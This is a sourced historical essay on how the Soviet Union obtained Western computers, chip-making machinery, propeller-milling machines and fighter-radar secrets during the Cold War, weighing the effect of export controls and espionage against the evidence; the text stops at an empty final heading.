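The order, the White House's *National Security Decision Memorandum 247* (1974), was milder than Weiss's summary of it. It raised the limit for computer exports under an easier procedure from 8 million to 32 million bits of data processed per second. Faster computers could still be exported, but only after a case-by-case review and for "demonstrably peaceful applications". The order also removed controls on some of the equipment that attaches to computers and told officials to cut the paperwork for licences. For know-how, factories and specialised programs, it only continued existing restrictions.

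Legal sales continued after the ban, and there were still several for President Jimmy Carter to cancel when he wanted to punish Moscow for invading Afghanistan. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers* (1980) mentions IBM systems that Soviet organisations had imported legally. Owning these systems allowed the organisations to take part in SHARE, the main IBM users' group, whose members exchanged programs and information.

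The order therefore loosened the controls on most computers. It could have created new work for Line X only on the largest machines, whose sale had already required special exceptions.

Line X was certainly trying to get embargoed computers, perhaps before 1974. Weiss recalls that the Commerce Department uncovered a dummy company set up to buy a single computer. Officials intercepted the shipping container and replaced the computer with sandbags and a rude note. Weiss gives no date, but he tells it alongside events of the early 1970s.

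### When Moscow chose IBM's design

In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that shared one design. Soviet institutes had each designed their own computers, which could not run one another's programs. In 1966 the Ministry of the Radio Industry ordered work on a compatible Soviet family, called Ryad ("row" or "series").

Viktor Przhijalkovskiy, Ryad's chief designer from 1977 to 1990, describes its origins in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*, which uses Ryad's official name. He writes that a joint commission of the Academy of Sciences and the GKNT recommended the IBM 360 architecture on 27 January 1967. The commission hoped that adopting IBM's architecture, the set of instructions and data formats that programs rely on, would make it possible to use existing Western software. A government decree of 30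 December 1967 assigned the first models to Soviet institutes. Chief designers from the Soviet Union and its allies confirmed the architecture in January 1969. That December, after a late challenge, the radio minister and a group of leading scientists decided to keep it.

Other sources date the decision differently. Holland (1974), in the RAND Corporation's *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, wrote that a senior Academy official had leaked it almost ten years earlier, around 1964, while the official history gave December 1969. The early date probably refers to an intention, since the commission did not make its recommendation until 1967. The CIA study also puts the final decision in 1969, but notes that Soviet and East German engineers had already tried the 360 architecture in earlier machines.

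Whichever of these dates is correct, Moscow chose IBM more than four years before Nixon's 1974 order, so the order cannot have started the copying. The first Ryad model passed its tests in 1971, and the family was officially introduced in May 1973, although very little of the equipment worked at the time.

Older controls did affect the choice. In 1967 Soviet experts were already arguing about whether to copy IBM under a strict American embargo and without reliable access to the original documents. Bodrova, Kalinov and Krasivskaya (2026), in *Production of Computing Technology in USSR*, found in Soviet archives that officials had considered putting everything into domestic designs, buying foreign machines to copy, or buying licences that came with documents, equipment and software. The officials thought licences would save the most money and time. The embargo presumably ruled out an IBM licence,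 which left copying.

But Moscow could have chosen a design that was easier to get. In 1969, Ryad's deputy chief designer for software, Bashir Rameev, made a late proposal to switch to computers that the British firm ICL and the German firm Siemens built under licence from the American company RCA. The Soviet Union already had some of these machines, and the Europeans were ready to help. Holland (1970) reported in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Volume 4, No. 9* that ICL had sold the Soviet Union four systems for nearly $5.7 million. The deputy radio minister, M. K. Sulim, who had launched the Ryad project, supported Rameev.

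Their opponents replied that engineers had already prepared a great deal of documentation for the IBM design. They also argued that IBM's software was more advanced, and that the Soviet Union could get it even under the embargo. The opponents won, and Rameev and Sulim left the project. Przhijalkovskiy is not a neutral witness, because he was on the winning side of the dispute.

Soviet designers thus turned down a willing supplier and chose a design whose documents they would have to obtain partly in secret. They wanted the IBM design because of its software and because it was the world's leading standard, and they treated the embargo as an obstacle. Western controls affected how Moscow obtained the design but do not seem to have made it more attractive.

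### The request for IBM 370 documents

In the mid-1970s the Ministry of the Radio Industry asked for technical documents on three models of the IBM 370, the successor to the 360. It also asked for data from 1974 or later on the operating system, and for information about new IBM projects. The VPK assigned this requirement to the KGB and named IBM in the United States as the source. The Office of the Secretary of Defense reproduced the requirement in its 1985 paper.

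The request probably came after Nixon's order, which is consistent with Weiss's account, but Ryad's timetable explains it at least as well. The second generation of Ryad computers was modelled on the IBM 370, and the first Ryad prototypes of that generation were ready in 1976. Once Soviet designers had committed to IBM's architecture, they needed to know about each new IBM model, whatever Washington decided about exports.

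According to the CIA study of 1980, the Soviet Union and its allies used almost every available means to collect technology for their Ryad computers. IBM's technical information, both public and proprietary, helped them more than the IBM hardware they acquired. They still had to do most of the engineering themselves, and no Ryad computer exactly matched an IBM model.

Soviet engineers may have tried to use IBM's microcode, the lowest level of software, directly in their first model, the ES-1020. It was practically useless because their circuits ran at different speeds from IBM's. Western experts judged that adapting IBM's operating systems took about as long as IBM had needed to write them. The commands stayed in English, so some operators had to work with a dictionary.

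For the second generation, Soviet officials also tried to buy a blanket licence for IBM's newer system software, but failed. IBM was moving more of its operating software into proprietary microcode, and CIA analysts predicted that the Soviets would spy on the company itself to keep their machines compatible. This was only a forecast, but it supports Weiss's argument better than the 1974 order does, because Moscow had come to depend on information that IBM published or supplied to customers, and the company was starting to keep more of it secret.

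### Seven VAX computers

Richard Mueller, a West German businessman, made the best-known attempt to smuggle computers to the Soviet Union. He had been involved in illegal technology exports to the Soviet bloc since the early 1970s. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, by 1978 he was dealing almost exclusively with Soviet foreign trade officials, some of them intelligence officers under cover. He met them in Moscow. At one time he had more than 75 firms in six Western countries. Between 1978 and 1983 he delivered computers and chip-making equipment worth at least several tens of millions of dollars.

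In late 1983 Mueller tried to send the Soviet Union seven large VAX computers made by the American firm Digital Equipment Corporation. His dummy firms in South Africa and West Germany had bought them in the United States, along with related hardware and software. Sweden and West Germany seized "much of it" on the way. The Pentagon's paper gives no count of the machines seized, so some of the seven may have got through.

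The VAX was useful for computer-aided chip design, in which the Soviet Union was behind. Soviet engineers needed better computers to design the chips for more advanced machines. The CIA's secret assessment *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) attributed the weakness in chip design partly to a late start and partly to the Soviet lag in computers.

The Soviets may also have wanted a VAX to copy. They already produced minicomputers modelled on Digital Equipment's earlier PDP-11 line, and some of these could run Digital's software unchanged. In 1981 an East European scientist said that the Soviets were developing a machine compatible with VAX software. The CIA expected them to finish it by the end of 1985, probably by copying a simpler VAX model whose processor fitted on four circuit boards instead of 23. But an order for seven machines suggests that Soviet factories or design bureaus meant to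 use them, since one or two would have been enough for copying.

Without export controls, a Soviet ministry could have bought the VAX, an ordinary commercial product, from its manufacturer and would not have needed Mueller to smuggle it. He was already in the business by the early 1970s, however, so the 1974 ban may not have brought him into it. The smuggling operation ran through trade officials and hired dealers at least as much as through Line X.

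### The missing supercomputer

Soviet leaders badly wanted a supercomputer, the fastest kind of machine for scientific calculation. Weiss cites Roald Sagdeev, later a science adviser to Gorbachev, who wrote in 1994 that they considered it a "strategic attribute" that a superpower had no excuse for lacking. Sagdeev thought the lack of a Soviet-made supercomputer was the most striking sign of a 15-year lag in computers and microelectronics. *Scientific Computing in the Soviet Union* recounts that in April 1987 Gorbachev called supercomputer development a top-priority task.

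According to Weiss, Line X did not obtain the designs for a large computer. He adds that Soviet scientists could not build one alone and that the 1974 order had stopped Western help. He does not explain why espionage failed or how hard Line X tried. The Office of the Secretary of Defense listed supercomputers among the products the Soviets were likely to target, but none of the three requirements it reproduced in full was for a supercomputer.

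A supercomputer would have been harder to divert than a VAX. The first American commercial model, the Cray-1, reached a customer in 1976, and its manufacturer delivered an average of seven machines a year up to 1984. Because only about 60 existed, the company and the American government could probably keep track of every buyer. Digital Equipment, by comparison, had installed almost 100,000 PDP-11 minicomputers by the end of 1981.

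A stolen design might not have been enough either. The nearest Soviet equivalent in the early 1980s was the Elbrus, from the Institute of Precision Mechanics and Computer Technology in Moscow. The CIA compared its structure to that of an American Burroughs computer first delivered in 1970, but thought the Elbrus much more ambitious, because it was supposed to combine up to ten processors. A source in 1982 knew of only one Elbrus with as many as two processors. The CIA suspected that the designers had no operating system able to manage more.

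The ten-processor version of the Elbrus-1 would in theory have performed only 12 million operations a second, and the agency considered even that figure optimistic. Its successor, the Elbrus-2, was meant to exceed 100 million, but a Soviet scientist said in September 1983 that nobody had yet produced one.

Soviet magnetic disks were also too slow. They were about ten years behind American ones, and Western engineers believed they would severely hamper any computer running above about 5 million operations a second. The ES-1050, a large Ryad model, used a type of chip that could run very fast but became extremely hot. Its designers also chose 12-layer circuit boards, apparently influenced by enthusiastic Western articles, although American engineers seldom used more than four layers for a similar number of chips. According to the CIA study of 1980, some of these computers barely worked for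 long periods after installation. Even with a full set of Cray drawings, a Soviet team would have faced the same problems with parts and manufacturing.

The CIA was fairly confident that the lack of very fast computers had delayed, weakened or ruled out some Soviet military systems, most likely missile defence and command systems that had to process large amounts of data at once. Among programmes that did not need such fast machines, it rarely found one that computer technology was holding back. Soviet weapons were often designed to need less computing, and the agency believed that important projects with modest requirements had enough computers.

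Of the computers it wanted, the Soviet Union most clearly failed to get the supercomputer. American controls were probably part of the reason, but Soviet industry might not have been able to build one even with the plans.

### What copying cost Soviet computing

Soviet officials chose a proven foreign design to save time and money. A CIA memorandum in the National Security Archive's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* found the project at least three years behind schedule and in serious trouble. Bodrova and colleagues give figures from Soviet planners' reports. In 1971 the radio ministry was supposed to make 20 of the smallest Ryad computers but made five. Another ministry received six the following year and could not use any of them because the manufacturer had delivered them without software. The new model cost one and a half times as much as the Minsk-32, an older Soviet computer that performed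 better.

Some of that expense came from military oversight rather than copying. In January 1969 the project's leaders gave military inspectors the final say over Ryad's development. In the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's history, Przhijalkovskiy complains that this made the machines heavier, slower to develop and more expensive, although the Defence Ministry bought no more than a fifth of them.

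Many Russian historians and memoirists see the decree of December 1967 as the point at which the Soviet Union gave up on its own computer designs. *How IBM Won* (Bodrova and Kalinov, 2025) argues that the government ignored alternatives from leading scientists, partly because ministries put their own interests first and partly because leaders did not understand how important computing would be.

The decree's text does not support the simplest version of this complaint. Bodrova, Kalinov and Krasivskaya (2025) studied it in *The Decree of the Council of Ministers of the USSR*, after the archives opened it to researchers in 2025. The decree called for more Soviet computers of existing types, and the wider plan for 1968–75 included 40 new plants and 24,300 machines. Within 18 months a senior party official reported that the plan was in trouble because the government had cut funding to little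 more than a third of what it had promised. Even so, these historians conclude that copying the IBM 360 led to a gradual decline in domestic design, though they concede that the domestic machines were not competitive.

Defenders of the decision point to the state of Soviet computing at the time. The president of the Academy of Sciences, Mstislav Keldysh, calculated that the United States made 22 times as many computers, with 65 times the total computing power. Academician A. A. Dorodnitsyn, who had chaired the 1967 commission, told the GKNT in 1969 that the country's stock of software was roughly where America's had been in 1960. Soviet researchers had found that programs for the IBM 360 needed a third to two-thirds as much memory as similar programs on leading Soviet machines. Kuzminskiy, a Russian author who compares Ryad with the Soviet BESM-6, adds that IBM's architecture became a kind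 of international standard in the 1970s, and that Ryad's engineers built their own hardware and software around it.

Because Soviet designers copied IBM's computers, they could not start on a new generation until they had seen IBM's. The first two generations of Ryad reached users seven to eight years after the IBM originals. The CIA predicted in 1980 that the delay would grow, so that by the late 1980s the Soviet bloc would be using general-purpose computers comparable to Western models of the early 1970s.

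Independent designers might not have done better. The institute that developed the Elbrus had shown little interest in leading the Ryad project and kept to its own designs, but it also fell far behind the Americans. Both groups depended on a Soviet electronics industry that could not supply enough good components. The largest Ryad model missed its 1972 deadline because the electronics ministry did not have the parts ready. Przhijalkovskiy writes in his history that an advanced type of chip, which IBM and its Japanese competitors were using by 1984, did not reach Soviet mass production until the end of Ryad's third generation.

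The critics' best argument is that Ryad took up too many people and too much money. By the early 1970s, about 6,000 people in the Soviet Union were developing it, even though the country was short of programmers and computer engineers. Some of them might have designed something better, but they would have had to build it with the same chips and disks.

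## Chip-making equipment and silicon bought through front companies

Soviet computer designers depended on an electronics industry that was short of good machines and of pure silicon, the raw material for chips. Electronics-grade silicon was not export-controlled before 1980, and the Soviet Union bought hundreds of tons of it, mostly from the United States, West Germany and Japan. Western governments then restricted the sales. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the Soviet Union kept acquiring silicon through diversions around the world.

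The published figure of "hundreds of tons" has no starting date, so it can't be converted to a yearly rate. The Pentagon paper gives no tonnage for the years after the restriction, which may have cut Soviet imports sharply or hardly at all. It also gives no prices for either period. Diverted silicon probably cost more, since the traders who handled such goods wanted to be paid for the trouble, but how much more is unknown.

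The Soviet need for silicon clearly came before the export restriction. The CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Projected Soviet Technological Needs*, an unclassified paper from the early 1980s, reports that Moscow wanted Western help to build two or three plants that would have more than doubled Soviet capacity to make polysilicon, the purified material from which manufacturers grow crystals. The restriction turned an ordinary purchase into smuggling, and it may have given Moscow another reason to produce silicon at home. It does not seem to have made silicon a target for espionage in the usual sense. A buyer who needs silicon by the ton has to find a supplier and a shipper, and has little use for an informant inside a company.

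### Machines for a whole industry

Western governments had embargoed some chip-making machinery well before 1980, so there is no similar pre-embargo period for comparison. In January 1976, the CIA was already writing about Soviet efforts to use embargoed machinery in *USSR Seeks to Build Advanced Semiconductor Industry with Embargoed Western Machinery*.

According to a Pentagon paper, the Soviet Union acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chip-making equipment from the early 1970s to the early 1980s. It needed the equipment for new factories, and by 1985 it had almost finished the buildings for its military chip production. The total includes uncontrolled machines that anyone could legally sell to Moscow, so it is not a count of smuggled goods. Elsewhere in the paper, however, the Pentagon attributes at least "several thousand" pieces over ten years to dishonest traders and intelligence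 operations. The two figures may be loose versions of the same estimate.

The machines covered every stage of production. A factory first grows a crystal of silicon and slices it into wafers. It makes masks, the plates that carry the circuit pattern, and uses them to print the pattern onto the wafers. It adds impurities to give parts of the silicon the right electrical properties. Then it cuts up the wafers, attaches wires and tests the chips. The Pentagon gave examples of what the Soviet Union obtained illegally in two consecutive years.

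| Machine | What it does | One year in the early 1970s | The next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crystal puller | Grows silicon crystals | 30 | 24 |
| Epitaxial reactor | Adds a thin layer of silicon to a wafer | None listed | 3 |
| Pattern generator | Draws the circuit pattern for a mask | None listed | 3 |
| Photorepeater | Repeats the pattern across a mask | None listed | 3 |
| Mask aligner | Lines up a mask with a wafer | 10 | None listed |
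| Diffusion furnace | Drives impurities into the silicon | 99 | 64 |
| Circuit tester | Checks finished circuits | 3 | 1 |

These examples alone total 142 machines in the first year and 98 in the second. Studying how a furnace works would not require 99 of them, so the quantities fit the trade diversion programme, which equipped factories, much better than the VPK's search for samples to copy.

The CIA estimated that with this equipment and know-how, the Soviet Union could produce enough microelectronics to meet all of its military needs, or half of its total needs, though actual output may have been lower. Trading companies were also shipping finished American and Japanese circuits to the Soviet bloc, perhaps as many as 100 million a year. Civilian and East European factories may have used many of them, but such a large trade suggests that the new plants left a considerable shortage.

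East European intelligence services also approached American chip firms through the firms' West European affiliates, according to the study that the Congressional Research Service reprinted. They recruited scientists, technicians and sales representatives, who passed on information when they travelled to Europe. A factory manager would have needed such information to decide which machines to order and how to run them.

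### How a diversion worked

A typical diversion began with a trader who knew the electronics business. Some traders volunteered, and Soviet officials spotted others. The Soviets checked a candidate's contacts and access to manufacturers, sometimes only superficially. They cared most about whether he could deliver on time, at about the agreed price and without trouble. He earned a negotiated fee or a commission, usually a percentage of the purchase price. Richard Mueller, who tried to ship the seven VAX computers, was one such trader.

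The trader then had to get past the licensing system. Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, explains that CoCom members could ask the importing country's government to certify that the buyer would receive the goods and would not re-export them without permission. They could also make the buyer declare what the goods were for. So the trader set up a dummy firm in a country where the manufacturer could legally sell, and named that firm or another harmless-looking company as the end user. The manufacturer, who rarely knew about the scheme, shipped the machine there. The dummy firm sent it on, often through several countries and under a false description.

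Transit countries were useful because few of their officials had the means or the motive to interfere. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) describes goods that went on to the Soviet bloc without being unloaded in the country that had supposedly bought them. Many of these countries were outside CoCom and had only small penalties for re-exporting. The National Academies' 1987 panel reported that even cooperative customs officers were reluctant to open sealed shipments in customs-free zones without strong evidence. Few officers had the technical skills to recognise a mislabelled machine.

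The panel cited a shipment of computers and related equipment, worth tens of millions of dollars, that the American government uncovered in July 1986. The goods had gone to Belgium and then to a Turkish buyer in Austria, where the authorities seized them. By then some components had reportedly reached the Soviet Union.

Moscow generally paid by letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay the seller once he presents agreed documents, such as proof of shipment. The smuggler could see that the money was there before he took any risks, and the Soviet buyer did not have to trust him with cash.

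The arrangement carried little risk for Soviet intelligence officers. They or their colleagues in the trade ministry usually settled the contract in Moscow, where Western police could not watch them, or hid it behind legitimate business. After that they had little or no contact with the trader, who rented the offices, bought the machines, stored and shipped them, and sometimes installed and serviced them. No officer had to meet an informant in a Western city or carry anything across a border. If the plan failed, the police could arrest the trader, but he was not under KGB discipline and often did not care whether his customers were spies or trade officials.

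For this reason the Office of the Secretary of Defense thought that stricter enforcement of trade law might do more against hired traders than counterintelligence would. The 1987 panel hoped for help from honest businessmen, who could notice when an unfamiliar company placed an order that made no commercial sense. Governments had generally failed to tell them that such information was valuable.

Soviet trade officers also used a slower method, placing legal orders with small Western firms until the firms depended on the business and then asking for an occasional illegal favour.

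By 1985 American officials had identified more than 300 firms in over 30 countries that took part in diversions. Nearly half of the diversions they detected involved computers or chip-making equipment. Some evidence suggested that the GRU was involved in more of these operations than the KGB, so Line X should not get most of the credit for acquiring the machines.

### Copying Intel's 8080A

Soviet engineers used their new factories mostly to copy Western chips. Collectors obtained the originals easily, and the Pentagon could trace most Soviet integrated circuits to a Western design. The best-known copy was the KR580IK80A, a modified version of Intel's eight-bit 8080A processor. The Soviets worked Intel's part number into their own. They also copied Texas Instruments' simpler 5400/7400 series of circuits and had been using the copies in weapons since the mid-1970s.

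To reverse-engineer a chip like the 8080A, engineers open its package and photograph the circuit under a microscope, removing one layer at a time. They work out from the photographs how the transistors connect, redraw the circuit and make their own masks. The 8080A had only a few thousand transistors, so a patient team could trace all of it. But the photographs do not show the temperatures, gases and timings that Intel used in manufacturing, so the engineers had to find a process that gave the same result on their own equipment.

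Copying a chip's design and manufacturing it both grew harder as chips became denser. The Pentagon expected that engineers copying the next generation of American and Japanese chips would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections, understand how they worked together, and master a longer series of processing steps. Each copy would take more time and require better Western machines, so a country that relied on copying would fall further behind.

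A 1987 National Academies panel considered reverse engineering "generally unproductive" for dense chips, because success depended more on the factory than on anything visible in the sample. American companies setting up plants abroad had found that, even with all the equipment and every detail of the process, they needed a lot of time and care to make the same product in quantity. The panel concluded that losing a few units of most products was unlikely to matter much militarily.

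It made an exception for "keystone equipment", machines that make large quantities of other hardware. The usual example was a set of precision grinders for ball bearings, which Moscow had bought legally. By this reasoning, as chips became harder to copy, a stolen chip became less useful and a chip-making machine more useful. Soviet factories would have wanted better machines even without Western export controls, because their method of designing chips required them.

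Gustafson found in *Selling the Russians the Rope?* that high-technology imports alone did not enable the Soviet Union to innovate independently. The CIA blamed the Soviet lag in computers partly on disputes between ministries, poor installation and late maintenance, and thought similar causes explained the lag in microelectronics and test equipment.

### How far behind Soviet chips were

According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the Western lead in microelectronics shrank from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in 1985, largely because of the equipment the Soviet Union had acquired. Weiss cites the Soviet scientist Roald Sagdeev, who wrote in 1994 of a 15-year lag, much longer than the 1985 figure.

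Even if the gap widened after 1985, as the Pentagon had warned it might, that would not reconcile the two estimates. A country that makes no progress falls behind by one year every year. If the Soviet Union had been six years behind in 1985 and made no further progress, it would have been about 12 years behind when it ceased to exist at the end of 1991. The two estimates must measure different things, or at least one of them is wrong.

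The Pentagon figure implies that Soviet microelectronics covered 16 years of Western progress in ten. At the midpoint of each range, the Soviet Union was at the West's 1964 level in 1975 and at its 1980 level in 1985. That pace is hard to believe for an entire industry but quite possible for its best factories, since a manufacturer that installs a five-year-old Western production line can soon make chips nearly as good as the West's were five years earlier. The Pentagon did not define its measure, but it was probably comparing the most advanced equipment and products on each side. That comparison would show little about how many good chips the Soviet Union made or whether it could develop the next generation alone.

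Sagdeev was describing computers as well as chips, and he judged the lag largely by the lack of a supercomputer. A supercomputer needs many fast chips, good disks, working software and an industry able to combine them, so a country could be 15 years behind in building supercomputers even if its best chip was only five years behind.

Both sources also had reasons to lean the way they did. The Pentagon was arguing that the West had lost much of its lead because of smuggled machines, while Sagdeev was looking back on the failures of a system that had collapsed. The estimates of two National Academies panels fall between theirs. In 1987 the first panel put the Soviet Union five to ten years behind in most dual-use technology and saw no sign that it was catching up. In 1991 the second still found it at least five to ten years behind in most key areas. But these were averages over many fields,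 so they cannot settle the question for microelectronics. The Pentagon's range is plausible for the best military chips, but Sagdeev's is the better guide to what Soviet industry could do with them.

### Toshiba, Kongsberg and the quiet propellers

The most notorious sale of controlled production equipment involved machines for shaping submarine propellers, not making chips. John Walker, who sold American naval secrets to the Soviet Union for nearly two decades, revealed that the US Navy was tracking Soviet submarines by the noise of their propellers. A propeller makes noise when its blades disturb the pressure of the water around them and when they cut through the uneven wake behind the hull. More accurately shaped blades are quieter, and Wrubel writes that the Soviet Union looked in the West for machines that could cut them.

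Early in 1980 the Soviet trade organisation Tekmashimport approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow. King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case* describes Tekmashimport as linked to the KGB. Wako Koeki brought in Toshiba Machine, just over half owned by the electronics group Toshiba. Toshiba Machine's catalogue included the MBP-110, a propeller-milling machine with nine axes, or independently controlled directions of movement. CoCom banned sales to the Soviet bloc of milling machines with more than two axes. Kongsberg Trade, part of a Norwegian state-owned arms company, agreed to supply the computers to guide the machines.

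The parties signed five contracts in 1981. Tekmashimport ordered four milling machines, with five years of service and spare parts, through C. Itoh, Toshiba Machine's usual export broker. Tekmashimport also bought a numerical controller, the computer that directs the cutting, from Kongsberg. Kongsberg contracted with Toshiba Machine to supply controllers for installation before the machines left Japan. The last two contracts gave Wako Koeki its finder's fees. To get their export licences, Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg declared that the machines had two axes and were going to a civilian plant in Leningrad.

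Toshiba Machine's deal with Kongsberg was simpler than a diversion through dummy firms because the manufacturers took part in the deception. Toshiba Machine used its normal broker, C. Itoh, to avoid suspicion, and The Christian Science Monitor reported that C. Itoh appeared to have known nothing of the deception. In a second deal, worth $10.7 million, Toshiba Machine left out Kongsberg and called its products drilling machines. The Japanese trade ministry approved both deals without question and learned of the deception only when a former employee of Wako Koeki wrote to it.

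The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reports that the court punished the company lightly. The time limit for prosecuting the sale of the machines had run out, so a Tokyo judge could convict Toshiba Machine and two executives only for supplying parts and software later. The fine was about $15,700, though the sale was worth $17 million, and the executives received suspended sentences.

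The Soviet navy wanted better propellers because of Walker's information, not because of the CoCom ban. The ban did force Tekmashimport to find sellers who were willing to lie.

American officials at first maintained that the machines had made Soviet submarines quieter. A Reagan administration statement of September 1987 cited their use in the Soviet quieting programme as an example of the damage that diversion could do (Reagan Library, 1987). The strongest version of the claim is in a footnote to the 1991 National Academies report, whose panel had seen classified evidence. According to the footnote, the Soviet Union used the machines to mass-produce low-noise propellers, which substantially reduced America's ability to detect and track Soviet ships and submarines. The chapter's main text is more cautious, and gives the machines as an example of imports that "may have removed" bottlenecks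 in military production.

The timing casts doubt on the stronger claim, that Toshiba's machines made Soviet propellers quieter. The panel dated the machines' arrival to late 1983 and early 1984. By the time of the trial, the Los Angeles Times noted, American authorities had contradicted one another about whether the propellers became quieter before or after the sale. If they became quieter before it, the machines could not have been the cause.

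The Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told* reported that Norwegian police had found that Kongsberg supplied 140 computerised milling devices to the Soviet Union through other countries between 1974 and 1984. Most went to European firms, which attached them to their own machines and re-exported them. Two ended up in China. The report credited these devices with helping to make silent propellers, though probably not all of them went to shipyards.

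Toshiba's investigators suggested that a French company, Forest Line, might have sold the Soviets similar machines first, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*. Toshiba employees visiting the Baltic factory said they had seen a Forest Line machine cutting a "very twisted propeller", of a shape that would suit a quiet submarine. Toshiba was trying to save its $2.3 billion of electronics sales in the United States, so its account needs outside support. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Probing Illegal Exports to Soviet Union* provides some, reporting that the Norwegian police had also named Forest Line among the European companies that had conspired to divert technology since the 1970s. That makes an earlier French sale credible, but it does not establish when the first quiet propeller was cut or on which machine.

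Toshiba's machines probably helped the Soviet Union make good propellers faster and in larger numbers. The evidence that Soviet submarines first became quieter because of these machines is much weaker.

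## Fighter radar and the space shuttle: a secret target and a largely open one

Front companies could buy milling machines and computers because Western manufacturers sold them commercially. But the design of an American fighter's radar was classified, and Hughes Aircraft, the California company that built the radars for the F-14, F-15 and F-18, could share it only with people who had clearance. The space shuttle was a civilian project, and NASA, the American space agency, published much of its engineering. Soviet designers badly wanted both technologies, so comparing them helps show what difference secrecy made.

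### How look-down radar works

A fighter's fire-control radar finds a target and supplies the data for aiming missiles at it. Older radars worked well only against aircraft at the fighter's own height or above. When the radar pointed down, much stronger echoes from the ground hid the echo of a low-flying aircraft. American bombers and cruise missiles flew low for this reason, so Soviet fighters needed a way to find them from above.

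Look-down/shoot-down radar distinguishes aircraft from the ground by speed. An echo from an approaching object returns at a slightly higher frequency than the radar sent out. The increase equals twice the closing speed divided by the radar's wavelength. If a fighter flies at 250 metres a second and its radar has a wavelength of 3 centimetres, echoes from the ground rise by at most about 17,000 cycles a second. A bomber coming head-on at the same speed closes at 500 metres a second, so its echo rises by about 33,000. The radar can filter out the ground's whole range of frequencies and still detect the bomber.

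Those shifts are tiny compared with the 10 billion cycles a second that such a radar transmits, so the transmitter has to be extremely steady. A processor then has to sort the echoes by frequency fast enough for the pilot to act on the result. A target flying across the fighter's path or away from it is harder to find, because its echo can fall among those from the ground. To shoot the target down, the missile has to pick out the same faint echo.

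### What the radar documents were worth

According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, documents on the F-18's radar became the technical basis for new look-down/shoot-down radars in the latest Soviet fighters. Soviet engineers adopted American methods for designing components, mapping terrain and sharpening the radar's picture in real time. They also used American algorithms for the fast Fourier transform, which sorts echoes by frequency. Two Americans had published the standard method in 1965, but Soviet designers could not look up how Hughes had made it work in a processor that fitted inside a fighter.

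Documents on the radars of all three American fighters helped Soviet work on four aircraft. The F-14 and F-18 papers also prompted two long-term projects to design a radar-guided missile from scratch, and helped Soviet engineers specify equipment to jam both aircraft's radars. Jamming gave Moscow a reason to spy that had little to do with technological backwardness, because even engineers who could build a better radar than Hughes would have wanted the Hughes documents to learn what they had to jam.

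The Soviets estimated that the F-18 documents saved them five years of development and 35 million rubles. The ruble figure is clear in the copy that Gates sent out but illegible in the Pentagon archive's scan. The paper adds that the labour saved was probably over a thousand man-years. Elsewhere it values research labour at just under 5,000 rubles a man-year, and at that rate 35 million rubles would pay for about 7,000 man-years. Either most of the saving came from things other than labour, or "over a thousand" is a very conservative minimum.

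The five-year saving is the largest that the paper claims for any project, and the paper describes the radar as one of the most successful uses of Western technology ever. The radar is therefore a best case and a poor guide to what stolen documents usually achieved. The saving also does not necessarily mean that the radars reached Soviet squadrons five years sooner. The Director of Central Intelligence estimated in 1984 that the Soviet Union routinely took five to ten years to get an acquired technology into a working weapon, though in some recent cases it had taken only two or three.

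### How Polish intelligence ran William Bell

The best-known source of radar secrets was William Bell, the Hughes engineer who sold classified reports to his neighbour between 1978 and 1981. According to Newsweek's *Poland's Man in Playa Del Ray* (1981), his money trouble followed a messy divorce and marriage to a flight attendant 25 years younger.

The neighbour was Marian Zacharski of Polamco. Texas Public Radio (2021) reports that he had come to sell lathes and was not yet an intelligence officer when he moved into Bell's apartment complex, though American officials believed his job was a cover. According to an account published by CrimeReads, he made sales of $30 million a year while he was running Bell.

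The Poles told Bell which documents to hand over. When he confessed, he gave the FBI a red notebook listing their requests. Some of these may have originated with the VPK, because the KGB and the GRU passed part of their assignments to allied services. Bell and Zacharski carried the material out by air, either straight to Warsaw or through Chicago, Geneva and Vienna.

The Wall Street Journal's *Convicted Spy Gave Polish Agent Details of Stealth, B1 Bombers and F15* (1982) lists what the CIA believed Bell had passed on, including the F-15's look-down/shoot-down radar, a "quiet" radar for the B-1 and stealth bombers, and the F-14's Phoenix missile. He also compromised the Patriot and Hawk anti-aircraft missiles, a submarine sonar, and radars for tanks and ships.

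Jerzy Koryciński, a Polish source for the CIA, revealed the case, which Hughes's own security had missed. The CIA kept the details from the FBI, and after 250 days of surveillance the FBI had hardly any evidence of espionage. Its agents questioned Bell on 23 June 1981, apparently because Zacharski had won a promotion and was about to leave Los Angeles. Bell confessed the same afternoon. He then wore a hidden recorder to Zacharski's door and asked whether he had supplied him with secret F-15 data. "Partially, I guess," Zacharski replied.

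The Los Angeles Times (1994) noted that prosecutors could try Zacharski because, unlike many spies, he had no diplomatic immunity. He received a life sentence. Bell, who testified against him, was sentenced to up to eight years in prison and fined $10,000.

The Pentagon's 1985 paper says Bell's documents saved the Soviet Union "several tens of millions of rubles" and about five years. It reports almost exactly the same saving for the F-18 radar, so it may have counted one saving twice. But Bell's link to the F-18 radar is uncertain, because the CIA's list, as reported by The Wall Street Journal, includes the F-15 and not the F-18. Bell worked on advanced and experimental radars at the company that made the radars for both aircraft, so he could have supplied documents on either. Adding the two savings together would be a mistake.

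The CIA's first estimate, in April 1982, was much higher. It predicted that Poland and the Soviet Union would save hundreds of millions of dollars in research. At the exchange rate the Pentagon used for the radar savings, about $1.57 to the ruble, even 90 million rubles is only about $140 million. The CIA may have been counting Polish and future savings as well, but the later figure is safer because it probably reflects what Soviet officials reported.

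In 1982 the CIA said only that Bell's material had "probably" reached Moscow, but another case makes that very likely. *Polish Spies in US Prey on High-Tech Military Secrets*, a press report from the period, describes documents that the American engineer James Harper allegedly sold to Polish agents. The agents received two commendations for the documents, one signed by Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB.

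Hughes was the ninth-largest American defence contractor, but it tied with another firm for only 15th place when contractors were ranked by how often Soviet requests named them. The number of requests is evidently a poor guide to how valuable a single source could be.

### A shuttle designed from public reports

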